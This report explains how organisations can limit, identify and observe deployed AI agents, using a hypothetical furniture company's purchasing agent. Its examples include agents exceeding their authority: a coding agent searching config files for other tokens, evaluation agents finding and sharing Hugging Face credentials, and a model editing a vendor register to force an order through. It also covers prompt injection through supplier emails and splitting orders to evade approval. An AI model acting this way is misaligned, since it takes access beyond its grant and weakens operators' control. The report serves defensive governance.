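# Operational control of deployed AI agents: what they can do, who owns their actions and what operators can see

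## What an operator has to know about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a reader to act on, an agent can send an email, change a database record or place an order itself. It can do this because someone has connected it to the relevant systems and given it credentials, which are the keys, tokens or passwords that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code.

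An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and configures its tools, instructions and credentials. Few operators trained the model and many did not write the software around it, yet the agent spends their money and sends messages from their addresses.

A hypothetical furniture maker runs a purchasing agent that reads supplier emails, looks up vendors in the company's register and issues purchase orders through the ordering system. The agent's written instructions allow it to order only from approved vendors and require it to pass any order above $5,000 to the head of purchasing. To save time, the IT department gave the agent the same rights as a human buyer. Those rights let it place orders of any size and edit the vendor register, though it has no need to edit the register.

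Published guidance uses much the same case. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

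### How an agent works

Suppose a buyer at the furniture company types a request for 2,000 cabinet hinges by the end of the month. A control program, the harness, passes this goal to the model along with the company's instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run an operation outside the model. This first call is to search the mailbox for hinge quotes. The harness runs the search and adds the three supplier emails it finds to the model's input. A second tool call looks up the cheapest supplier in the register, and a third creates a purchase order for $3,800. The ordering system returns an order number, the model writes a short message to the buyer, and the loop ends.

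*Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes the same cycle in general terms. At each step, the harness gives the model the task and the history of tool calls and their results, and the model either produces the next tool call or decides that the task is complete. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as what makes something an agent. A script that always searches, looks up and orders in that sequence would not count, even if a language model wrote the covering email.

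Because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last, nobody writes the sequence down in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files travel receipts. The expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. The original request mentioned neither the policy nor the drive.

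The model only produces output, which the harness interprets and, with the tools, turns into an action such as making a payment or deleting a file. Other software or a person can therefore intervene between the request and the action. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's working text, so a supplier's email ends up alongside the company's own instructions, and a dishonest supplier can try to exploit that.

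### The parties

Several parties are involved in the hinge order. The developer trained the model. Another company wrote the harness and sells the agent product, a purchasing assistant. The furniture maker is the operator, and the buyer who typed the request is the user. The agent also acts on outside systems and people, such as the supplier whose sales system receives the order. One firm can fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also makes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two products that run them as agents. An operator with its own programmers may write its own harness.

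The names for these roles vary. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, which correspond roughly to developer, product maker and operator. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), further divides the middle of the chain into companies that provide platforms and companies that build systems or apps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) defines a deployer as anyone who adapts a trained model to a particular use, so one chain may contain several deployers. It also uses the term "recipient" for the person or organisation that is affected by the action but had no part in producing it.

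No single party can see everything involved in an agent's operation. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which deals with tracing harmful agents, the model's developer sees the calls that reach its model, but not the agent's tools, the environment it runs in or its external actions. An investigator on the receiving end can observe the agent's behaviour, but not the model calls or the customer account behind them. In the hinge case, the developer's servers process whatever text the harness sends, including the order number, but the developer cannot look inside the ordering system. The supplier sees an order from a furniture company and may not know that a program placed it.

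The operator is better placed than either because it owns the mailbox, the register and the ordering system. This is one reason the developer cannot be the only one managing risk. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The paper also notes that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive material from its training data, are easier to treat in the model than in every product built on it.

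### Three questions

An operator needs to know what its agent can do, who owns the agent's actions, and how much of them the operator can see. In TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue*, the chief information officer of the software company iManage writes that few organisations can say with confidence how many agents they run, what each may touch and who is accountable when something goes wrong. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) lists five questions: whether the organisation knows that the agent exists; what the agent provably is; whether it may take a given action; what happened, in a form an outsider can check; and what the agent is made of and whether that has changed. Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, a company that builds control software for agents.

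**What can it do?** With ordinary software, a programmer can read the code and list the operations it may call. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that this does not work for an agent, because the model picks the action and composes its details at the moment of the call. For example, an order for 2,000 hinges from one supplier at one price is not on any list until the model writes it. Past behaviour does not show everything an agent can do either. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, and Reid and colleagues separate the ability to succeed at a task from the ability to succeed at it every time. A buyer who has watched fifty correct orders go through knows only what the agent usually does.

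**Who owns its actions?** "Own" has at least two meanings here. Inside the company, the owner is the person or team that can change the agent or switch it off and has to respond when it misbehaves. Outside the company, the owner is whoever bears the loss, which contracts and courts determine. The head of purchasing may therefore own the agent on the organisation chart while the company, or conceivably the product's maker, pays for the unwanted hinges. Both meanings assume that someone can tell which agent acted. If the IT department had lent the agent a buyer's personal login, its orders would look like that buyer's orders in every log.

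**What can the operator see?** An operator needs to see which agents exist as well as what they do. Anyone at the furniture company who can reach a model over the internet can set up another agent without telling the IT department. The company may want to follow the agents it does know about as they work, or reconstruct events later from a trace, the ordered record of one run, but neither is automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that some tools act outside the monitored part of the system. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes Zack Korman, who runs a security firm, asking whether a company would notice if a coding agent left alone on a long task started to hack another firm.

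### Skill, access and authority

An agent's capability, meaning what it can do in practice, depends on the model's skill and the agent's access. Access covers everything that the agent's tools, credentials and network connections let it do, whether or not anyone intended it. In Anthropic's example, a skilled model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it. Capability is separate from authority, which is what the agent is permitted to do.

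A little notation helps. Let *S* be the set of actions that the model has the skill to carry out, *X* the set that its access permits, and *L* the set that it has leave to take. Capability is then the overlap, *S* ∩ *X*. The actions that should worry an operator are those inside this overlap and outside *L*, because the agent can take them and may not. A $40,000 order from the purchasing agent is one. Actions in *L* but outside the overlap are mostly a nuisance: the company might be glad for the agent to telephone suppliers, but it has no telephone tool. (The sets are tidier than reality, since skill comes in degrees.)

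Some documents don't keep these terms apart. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, and also calls this "authority" or "capabilities". But the framework usefully separates action-space from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed. With the same tools, the purchasing agent could draft each order for a buyer to approve, or place orders all day and have the buyer look them over in the evening.

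Skill, access and authority can each change while the other two stay put, and an operator may hear of only one of the changes.

An agent's skill changes when the product's maker switches to a newer model. For example, the old model might give up whenever the ordering system rejects an unapproved vendor, while the new one works out why the order failed, finds that it can edit the vendor register, and adds the vendor itself. The credentials and rules are the same for both models. The old model could also have edited the register but never did.

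Access changes when an administrator connects the shared drive for another project and the purchasing agent gains the connection too. It can also change with where the agent runs. Anthropic observes that the same agent reaches different data on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. A list of tools can badly understate access because a single entry, such as "browser", can cover many actions. IMDA notes that an agent with a computer and a browser can take any action that a person could take with them.

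An agent's authority can change while its software stays the same. If cash runs short and the finance director lowers the limit to $1,000, the agent has less authority but the same capability. An order approved under the old limit may sit in a queue and go out after the new limit takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its firm has tested and approved for ordinary market conditions. If a severe disruption takes the market outside those conditions, the agent's justified authority shrinks because the tests no longer support letting it trade alone, even though its model, strategy, tools and credentials are unchanged. The paper also distinguishes standing permission from permission for a particular act. An agent allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, for example, may still have to wait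 for a compliance check on an $8,000 order.

### Four approaches

Operators have four broad ways of getting answers. Engineering controls are software and settings outside the model that limit, identify and record what an agent does, such as credentials that work only for the current task. Policies are rules, set by a legislature or the company itself, about what agents may do and who is accountable for them. Documentation is a written account of the agent's purpose, components, permissions, tests and owner. In an audit, someone other than the people who run the system checks its records or behaviour against stated requirements.

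Applied to the purchasing agent, the four would tell the furniture maker different things.

| Approach | What can it do? | Who owns its actions? | What can the operator see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | The ordering system rejects any order from the agent above $5,000. | Each order carries the agent's own identity, which links to a team. | A trace lists the emails, lookups and orders in each run. |
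| Policy | The agent may order up to $5,000, from approved vendors only. | The head of purchasing answers for the agent. | Staff must keep order records and report mistakes. |
| Documentation | A file lists the model, tools and permissions as of its last update. | The file names the owner and the product's maker. | The file describes which logs exist and who holds them. |
| Audit | A sample of past orders reveals any that broke the limit. | The auditor finds out whether the named owner really reviews the agent's work. | The auditor tests whether the records are complete enough to reconstruct an order. |

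Published guidance usually combines these approaches. In one document, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends tight permissions, continuous monitoring, regular audits and policies that define legal accountability. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's reach at the planning stage, assign responsibility to people, apply technical controls and prepare the agent's users. The dispute is over which approach to mainly rely on when an agent is about to do something it should not.

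Oswal and Cadeddu emphasize engineering. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model, whereas its authority comes from how it is deployed. They call a decision made after an action has taken effect "not a control but a report". They accept that simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will need proof of what it did.

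Shajari, who also proposes a technical system, is more guarded about how far software can replace the way organisations manage people. A company can give a human buyer wide discretion because the buyer is supervised, exercises professional judgement and can be dismissed. Software can reproduce some of these safeguards, for example by turning separation of duties into a required second approval. But writing a social or ethical requirement in machine-readable form does not make it more binding if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

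At the furniture company, the disagreement is partly about whether a $5,000 limit in the agent's instructions is enough, or whether the ordering system itself has to refuse the larger order. It is also about whether the company can wait until the end of the month to find a bad order, which depends largely on whether the supplier takes hinges back. If 20,000 hinges arrive instead of 2,000, the furniture company, the product's maker and the developer may also disagree about who has to pay for them.

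## Engineering controls: limiting what an agent can do

Supporters of engineering controls want the ordering system, as well as the agent's instructions, to enforce the $5,000 limit. A model may misread or ignore an instruction, but the ordering system rejects a $40,000 order regardless of which model runs the agent or what that model has just read.

### The case for controls at runtime

Oswal and Cadeddu base their argument on three features of agents: agents choose their own actions, companies discover them more often than they set them up, and each one is short-lived. An instance may exist for only one task, so if a person has to register it first, staff will skip registration or run the agent outside the control.

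Older security tools are poorly suited to such agents. A gateway that controls traffic between programs can allow or block the purchasing agent's access to the ordering system, but the company mostly cares about the request's contents, such as the vendor and the amount. Checks inside the agent's own program can examine these details, but the team that changes the agent also changes those checks, often in the same release, and whatever breaks the agent may break them too.

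The paper proposes five building blocks, or primitives, one for each of the questions it starts from.

| Primitive | What it does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds unregistered agents and records attempts at actions that no rule covers | A buyer's homemade ordering agent runs outside every other control |
| Identity | Gives each running agent a short-lived proof of what it is | Any program can pass itself off as the purchasing agent |
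| Governance | Allows or refuses each action before it takes effect | The company learns of a $40,000 order from the invoice |
| Attestation | Keeps a signed record that an outsider can check | In a dispute, the supplier has only the company's word |
| Supply chain | Tracks the model, tools and software that make up the agent | An agent with a tampered component passes every other check |

The system refuses any action that no rule permits and adds that type of action to a list for the operator. If the purchasing agent tries to claim a refund, which nobody foresaw, the system blocks the claim and the company learns from the list that it needs a rule about refunds. The system also checks a kill switch on every request, so an operator can stop a running agent at its next action.

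With these controls, each action waits for a network round trip and a policy decision, and when the checking service fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Oswal and Cadeddu accept these drawbacks because a control that lets everything through during a fault offers no protection when it is most needed. Their evidence is thin because the system runs only in a few private pilots without measured outcomes. The supply-chain checks and the scanner for unregistered agents are not yet connected to it. They also admit that one of their components for verifying records did not verify any for fifty days, while its status read as ready.

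Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides controls by where they are enforced. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, and four other planes carry out the decision. For the hinge order, the network plane would open a connection to the ordering system, the identity plane would issue a credential, the endpoint plane would check the machine that runs the agent, and the data plane would limit which emails the agent can retrieve. Companies already have tools in all four places, but each tool decides separately, using incomplete information. Tallam wants a single decision based on the agent's plan and its earlier actions.

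Both designs decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect, and refuse it if a required check fails. Neither covers the model's own behaviour. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a ruling on each action and its details, while Tallam's reasoning plane also tracks the session, because an agent may do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential contract and to email a supplier, but emailing the supplier straight after reading the contract may leak it. However, none of Tallam's planes searches for unregistered agents.

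Besides allowing or blocking an action, Tallam's system can also pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what has already happened. In Tallam's tests, the core of the policy engine reaches a decision in under ten microseconds. The whole architecture has not yet been tested with a live agent.

### Least privilege and excess access

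Both designs apply least privilege, a rule from the 1970s. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this the first principle for agents and recommends that permissions change as the task does.

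The rule applies to an agent at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists these levels as which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the call, how much data comes back, and what authority the agent can hand to another agent. For example, a lookup in the vendor register could return a supplier's name and status but not its bank details.

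Few organisations come close to granting only the permissions a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. These figures describe computing in general, but organisations give agents excess permissions too.

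An operator can put a number on the problem. Let *K* be the set of credentials that an agent can obtain during a task, *P*(*k*) the permissions that credential *k* gives, and *N* the permissions that the task needs. Excess access is then everything in the union of the *P*(*k*) that is not in *N*:

*E* = (⋃ *P*(*k*) for all *k* in *K*) \ *N*

*K* includes any keys the agent can obtain, even those nobody meant it to have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that got a login error and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

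In this example with invented numbers, the purchasing agent gets 14 permissions from its ordering account, 6 from its mailbox account and 8 from its register account. Three of the register permissions duplicate ones in the ordering account, so the agent has 14 + 6 + 8 − 3 = 25 distinct permissions. The hinge order needs four of them: search the mailbox, read a message, look up a vendor and create an order. The agent's excess access is therefore 21 permissions.

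Suppose that the shared drive holds an old script containing a database administrator's key. The key gives 40 permissions, 15 of which the agent already has, so the union grows to 50 and the excess to 46. The company could then replace the three accounts with a single token that carries only the four necessary permissions. If the key includes two of those four, the union is still 42 and the excess 38. Most of the risk came from the key in the script, which would not appear in any list of the agent's official permissions.

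*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) weighted permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, because a plain count would give reading a price list the same weight as deleting a vendor. The test used an imaginary company with six departments and 600 written tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed. Compared with giving an agent every permission, limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Using a small language model to read each task and predict the necessary permissions removed 84.4%.

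Setting permissions task by task also withheld at least one needed permission on 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had set 10% in advance as the most a real company could accept. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced the share to 11%, but it granted an unnecessary permission on 42% of tasks, up from 23%. The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it counts wrongly withheld permissions as reductions in exposure.

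Real tasks also change along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the open issues in a software project, which needs only read access, and then to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. Tight permissions therefore lead to requests for more access, and a person or an automated system has to decide whether to grant them.

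### One order from request to execution

Suppose the buyer doubles the hinge order to 4,000. The price comes to $7,600, which is over the limit.

When the task begins, a credential service issues the agent a token that expires after fifteen minutes. The token lets the agent read supplier quotes, look up vendors and create one order. The agent cannot edit the vendor register, so it cannot add its own vendor even if it tries.

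The harness runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code with both restrictions. Anthropic says both are needed because a hijacked agent could send private files out if it had no network limits, and could break out of the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits. The purchasing agent's sandbox connects only to the mailbox, the register and the ordering system, so the agent can't reach the shared drive or the old script on it. The agent could still leak data because it has to write to suppliers, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandbox that allows outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

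The model now produces a tool call to order 4,000 hinges from a named vendor for $7,600. A separate program compares these values with the company's rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid an action first, then the rules that allow one, and sending whatever remains to a person. Here, the program would refuse an order from an unapproved vendor and approve any other order below $5,000. This order meets neither condition, so it goes to the head of purchasing.

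The check must cover more than a single order, or the agent could avoid it by placing two orders of $3,800. Tallam calls this "approval evasion" and proposes attaching the approval to the underlying power, here the power to spend, so that it applies whatever route the agent takes. The furniture company could do this by adding up the agent's orders for the day.

The head of purchasing sees the vendor, quantity, price and losing quotes before approving the order. Her approval should cover only this exact call, so that if the quantity changes from 4,000 hinges to 40,000, she has to approve the order again. The harness then passes the call to the ordering system, which checks the token again and creates the order. The request carries a unique number. If the connection drops and the agent retries, the system recognises the number and does not order another 4,000 hinges.

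### Making actions reversible

Stopping an agent's call to an ordering system takes almost no effort before the system accepts it. Afterwards, somebody has to undo it, if they can. A changed database record can be restored to its old value, for example, but a sent email can't be taken back. Tallam sorts actions by whether a second action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

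A system's designers can often move an action into a safer group. With delayed deletion, when an agent deletes a vendor's record, the system only hides it, then erases it thirty days later unless someone restores it. Only an account that the agent cannot access should be able to erase records immediately, since otherwise the agent could bypass the delay. Purchase orders could also wait in an outbox for an hour before they go to suppliers. The company would get its hinges an hour later, but it could cancel a mistaken order without contacting the supplier.

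Reversible actions also need less checking. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic mode in which the agent edits files inside its project without a separate review, because version control lets users inspect and revert the changes. Shell commands and actions outside the project are checked. Users seem to want this sort of arrangement. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 software developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

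However, an undo function restores only the company's own records. If the agent has emailed one supplier's confidential quote to another, the second supplier will still know the price after the company deletes its copy of the email.

### What human approval costs

Having a person approve every action seems the safest control, but it takes the most staff time. If the purchasing agent takes 500 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing that one agent takes four hours and ten minutes a day. Reviewing 2% of the actions, or ten a day, would take five minutes.

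If five of the 500 actions are harmful and the company picks its ten for review at random, the chance of including even one harmful action is about 10%. The company therefore needs rules that send the reviewer the large, unusual and irreversible actions. Even the full four hours of review would catch less than one might expect, because people do not keep reading.

Most published figures come from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans differently from repeated requests to run commands.

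Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. It replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, and the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own files may well refuse more often, but these limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

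University researchers found similar habits in a survey. Wu and colleagues report that 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who said they carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%).

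People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time, while 20.6% approved them by default. According to an account of Anthropic's usage research posted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, new users of Claude Code approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be sensible for code but is less so for a payment that clears in a second.

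Approval can also fail because the prompt tells the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action. Showing reviewers the effect of an action, such as "deletes 212 vendor records", might help more than asking them to concentrate.

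Letting people set rules in advance does not eliminate approval prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and 81% of their choices were "ask". When asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. Some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it, but an operator who relies on "ask" to stop such actions should expect people to approve many of them.

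Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model as the reviewer. Anthropic's automatic mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier, harder test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends requests to leave the sandbox to a separate agent, without expanding what the sandbox itself allows. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in the company's internal traffic. That is higher than the approval rate of Claude Code's human users, so the rate alone is a poor measure of how careful a reviewer is.

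By these numbers, a model reviews routine commands better than a tired person does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The furniture company could divide its reviews the same way, using fixed rules for ordinary orders, an automatic reviewer for unusual ones, and the head of purchasing for the few that are large or hard to cancel.

### Who sets the limits, and harm within them

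None of these controls can determine that the limit should be $5,000. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the customer writes the rules, and the software would enforce a $50,000 limit just as reliably. The Singapore Consensus assigns duties to agent developers, organisations that deploy agents and cloud platforms, but those duties concern who configures what, so someone still has to choose the amount.

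If an organization doesn't decide how much autonomy its agents have, the individuals using them will. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between kinds of work for 2.1%, with the rest unexplained. If buyers behave the same way, the purchasing agent's autonomy will depend more on who is using it than on what it is buying.

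An agent can also do harm without breaking any limit. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions which seem harmless individually can be dangerous together, and that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Tallam's session rules can stop such combinations if someone has anticipated them. Banning combinations outright also blocks legitimate work. When Noyan removed the model that predicted permissions and relied on department limits plus banned combinations, the bans reduced the permissions available to three departments by a weighted 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

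Some mistakes don't even involve a combination that a rule could forbid. An agent might order 2,000 hinges from an approved vendor for $3,800, for a cabinet that the company stopped making in the spring. The token is valid, the agent stays within its sandbox and the amount is under the limit. A reviewer would have to know which cabinets the company still makes to object.

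## Engineering controls: identity and ownership

An AI agent at a furniture company might order 2,000 hinges for a cabinet the company no longer makes, leaving someone to check the ordering system's log to find out who bought them. If the agent signed in with a buyer's personal login, the log shows that buyer's name, even if he was away at the time. If the agent used a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) that three other programs share, the log shows only that one of the four programs placed the order, without naming a person.

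Giving an agent one's own login has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They warn that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who approved a transaction so that the person cannot later deny it. At the furniture company, the buyer could blame the agent for a bad order he placed himself, and the company could blame the buyer for one the agent placed.

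An API key, a secret code that one program presents to another, is weak evidence of who is acting, because anyone with a copy can use it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. About 700 agents took part. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. A log that identifies users only by their credentials would attribute anything done with those credentials to their rightful holders.

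### What the agent's name refers to

The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own identity, but "the purchasing agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated to the agent. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. The company needs to know which process placed the hinge order to trace it, but can usually assign an owner from the configuration alone.

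The agent's name also stays the same when the product's maker switches to a newer model, and the ordering system's log may not show the change.

### Delegated access, step by step

Most proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead act with authority the user has delegated, while remaining visibly separate from the user. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, supported South's work on the paper.

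The IT department first registers the purchasing agent and arranges for it to get its own credential. One method is SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. Before issuing a short-lived credential, a service checks details of the process, such as which account it runs under and which software image it started from. Another program on the same machine therefore can't obtain the agent's credential just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

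The buyer then signs in and sees a consent screen listing the permissions the agent has requested, in this case to look up vendors and create an order. When he agrees, the company's authorization server issues a token in his name.

Before placing the order, the agent sends the buyer's token and its own credential to the authorization server, which exchanges them for a new token that identifies both parties. If the agent placed the order with the buyer's token, it would look like the buyer. The ordering system checks the new token before it accepts the order.

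| Part of the token | Value for the hinge order | What the ordering system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The buyer | Whether the buyer may place this order |
| Actor | The purchasing agent | Whether the agent may place it |
| Scope | Create one order | Whether the request is for anything else |
| Audience | The ordering system | Whether the token was meant for another system |
| Expiry | Fifteen minutes after issue | Whether the time has run out |

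The log can now record the buyer and the agent separately. A thief who copies the token could still use it until it expires, unless the authorization server ties the token to a private key that only the agent holds. Each request then needs a fresh signature made with that key.

Agents often work while the user is away. If an agent needs a permission the user hasn't granted, it can ask the authorization server, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues another token if the user approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this process can keep up with the number of requests agents make. It would also be less effective if people approved prompts without reading them.

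*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) instead proposes three tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to both. In a dispute, the company could then produce the buyer's signature, whereas with token exchange it would have to rely on its authorization server's records of what he agreed to.

In either design, the checks verify who is making a request, but not whether it makes sense. Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate the container and not the content.

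### When the agent may do more than its user

Suppose a trainee buyer may place orders of up to $1,000 and the purchasing agent may place orders of up to $5,000. The trainee asks the agent to order $3,800 worth of hinges. If the agent uses its own service account, the ordering system checks the order against the agent's limit and accepts it, so the trainee spends nearly four times his own limit without breaking into any system.

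Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights to carry out instructions from a person or text without those rights. The person may be an outsider, such as a dishonest supplier who hides an instruction in an email. The agent might then carry it out with rights the supplier could never have obtained.

The token exchange allows a stricter rule. Let *U* be what the user may do, *A* what the agent may do, and *G* what the user has granted for this task. The receiving system should allow only actions in all three sets:

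*R* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *G*

With a service account alone, the system checks only the agent's permissions (*A*), so anyone who can talk to the agent can have it do anything in *A*, including things their own permissions (*U*) don't allow. With the two-party token, the ordering system also checks the trainee's $1,000 limit and refuses the order.

The same rule applies to reading records. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They say an agent should not be able to fetch a record that the person it works for cannot open in the normal application. The filter has to act before the record reaches the model, because a user may get the model to ignore an instruction to keep the record secret. AWS sells security services to companies that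 run agents, though the advice doesn't depend on buying them.

Checking the token only when an agent signs in may not be enough. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that signs in to an MCP server implicitly gains access to every tool on that server, and the tools run with the server's rights. The trainee's limit then no longer applies unless the server passes his identity to the ordering system.

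An agent sometimes needs information that its user is not allowed to see. For instance, it might have to compare a supplier's bank details with a fraud list. A separate tool could make the comparison and return only a yes or no, which would keep the details from both the user and the model.

### When one agent delegates to another

The purchasing agent might pass the delivery to a freight agent, which asks a customs agent to file the import papers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains how the buyer's identity gets lost in such a chain. One agent summarises the task, the next receives part of the summary, and eventually one calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The customs system can confirm that a genuine customs agent filed the papers, but not that anyone at the furniture company wanted them filed.

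OAuth was not designed for agents delegating tasks to one another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that passes a developer's task to a ticketing agent, which would take several tokens nested inside one another. Nesting preserves the names of those involved, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token can already list everyone who has acted in the chain, but that the list does not reduce what any of them may do.

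Rights should shrink at every handover. If the buyer grants the purchasing agent rights *G*₁, and that agent passes rights *G*₂ to the freight agent, then *G*₂ should lie inside *G*₁, and so on down the chain. The freight agent could book a delivery for this order but could not create another order. This rule is hard to enforce because the systems along the chain lack a common vocabulary for permissions. A customs system cannot automatically determine whether "manage shipments" at a freight company is narrower or wider than "arrange delivery" at a furniture company.

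Withdrawing permission is also hard when agents are shared. If the buyer cancels his order while the freight agent is working for three colleagues, shutting off the agent would stop their deliveries too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that maps delegations as a graph and removes individual links. The freight agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path to it remains valid.

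Several research designs now attach a limited permission, and evidence of where it came from, to each handover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this agreement among designs comes from a few early sources. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every system in a long chain trace a request back to a person. South considers existing standards adequate for the simpler case of one agent that uses a company's internal tools for a signed-in employee. Problems arise when agents delegate to other agents or connect to another company, whose systems have no prior reason to trust the first company's authorization server.

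### NIST's concept paper and standards initiative

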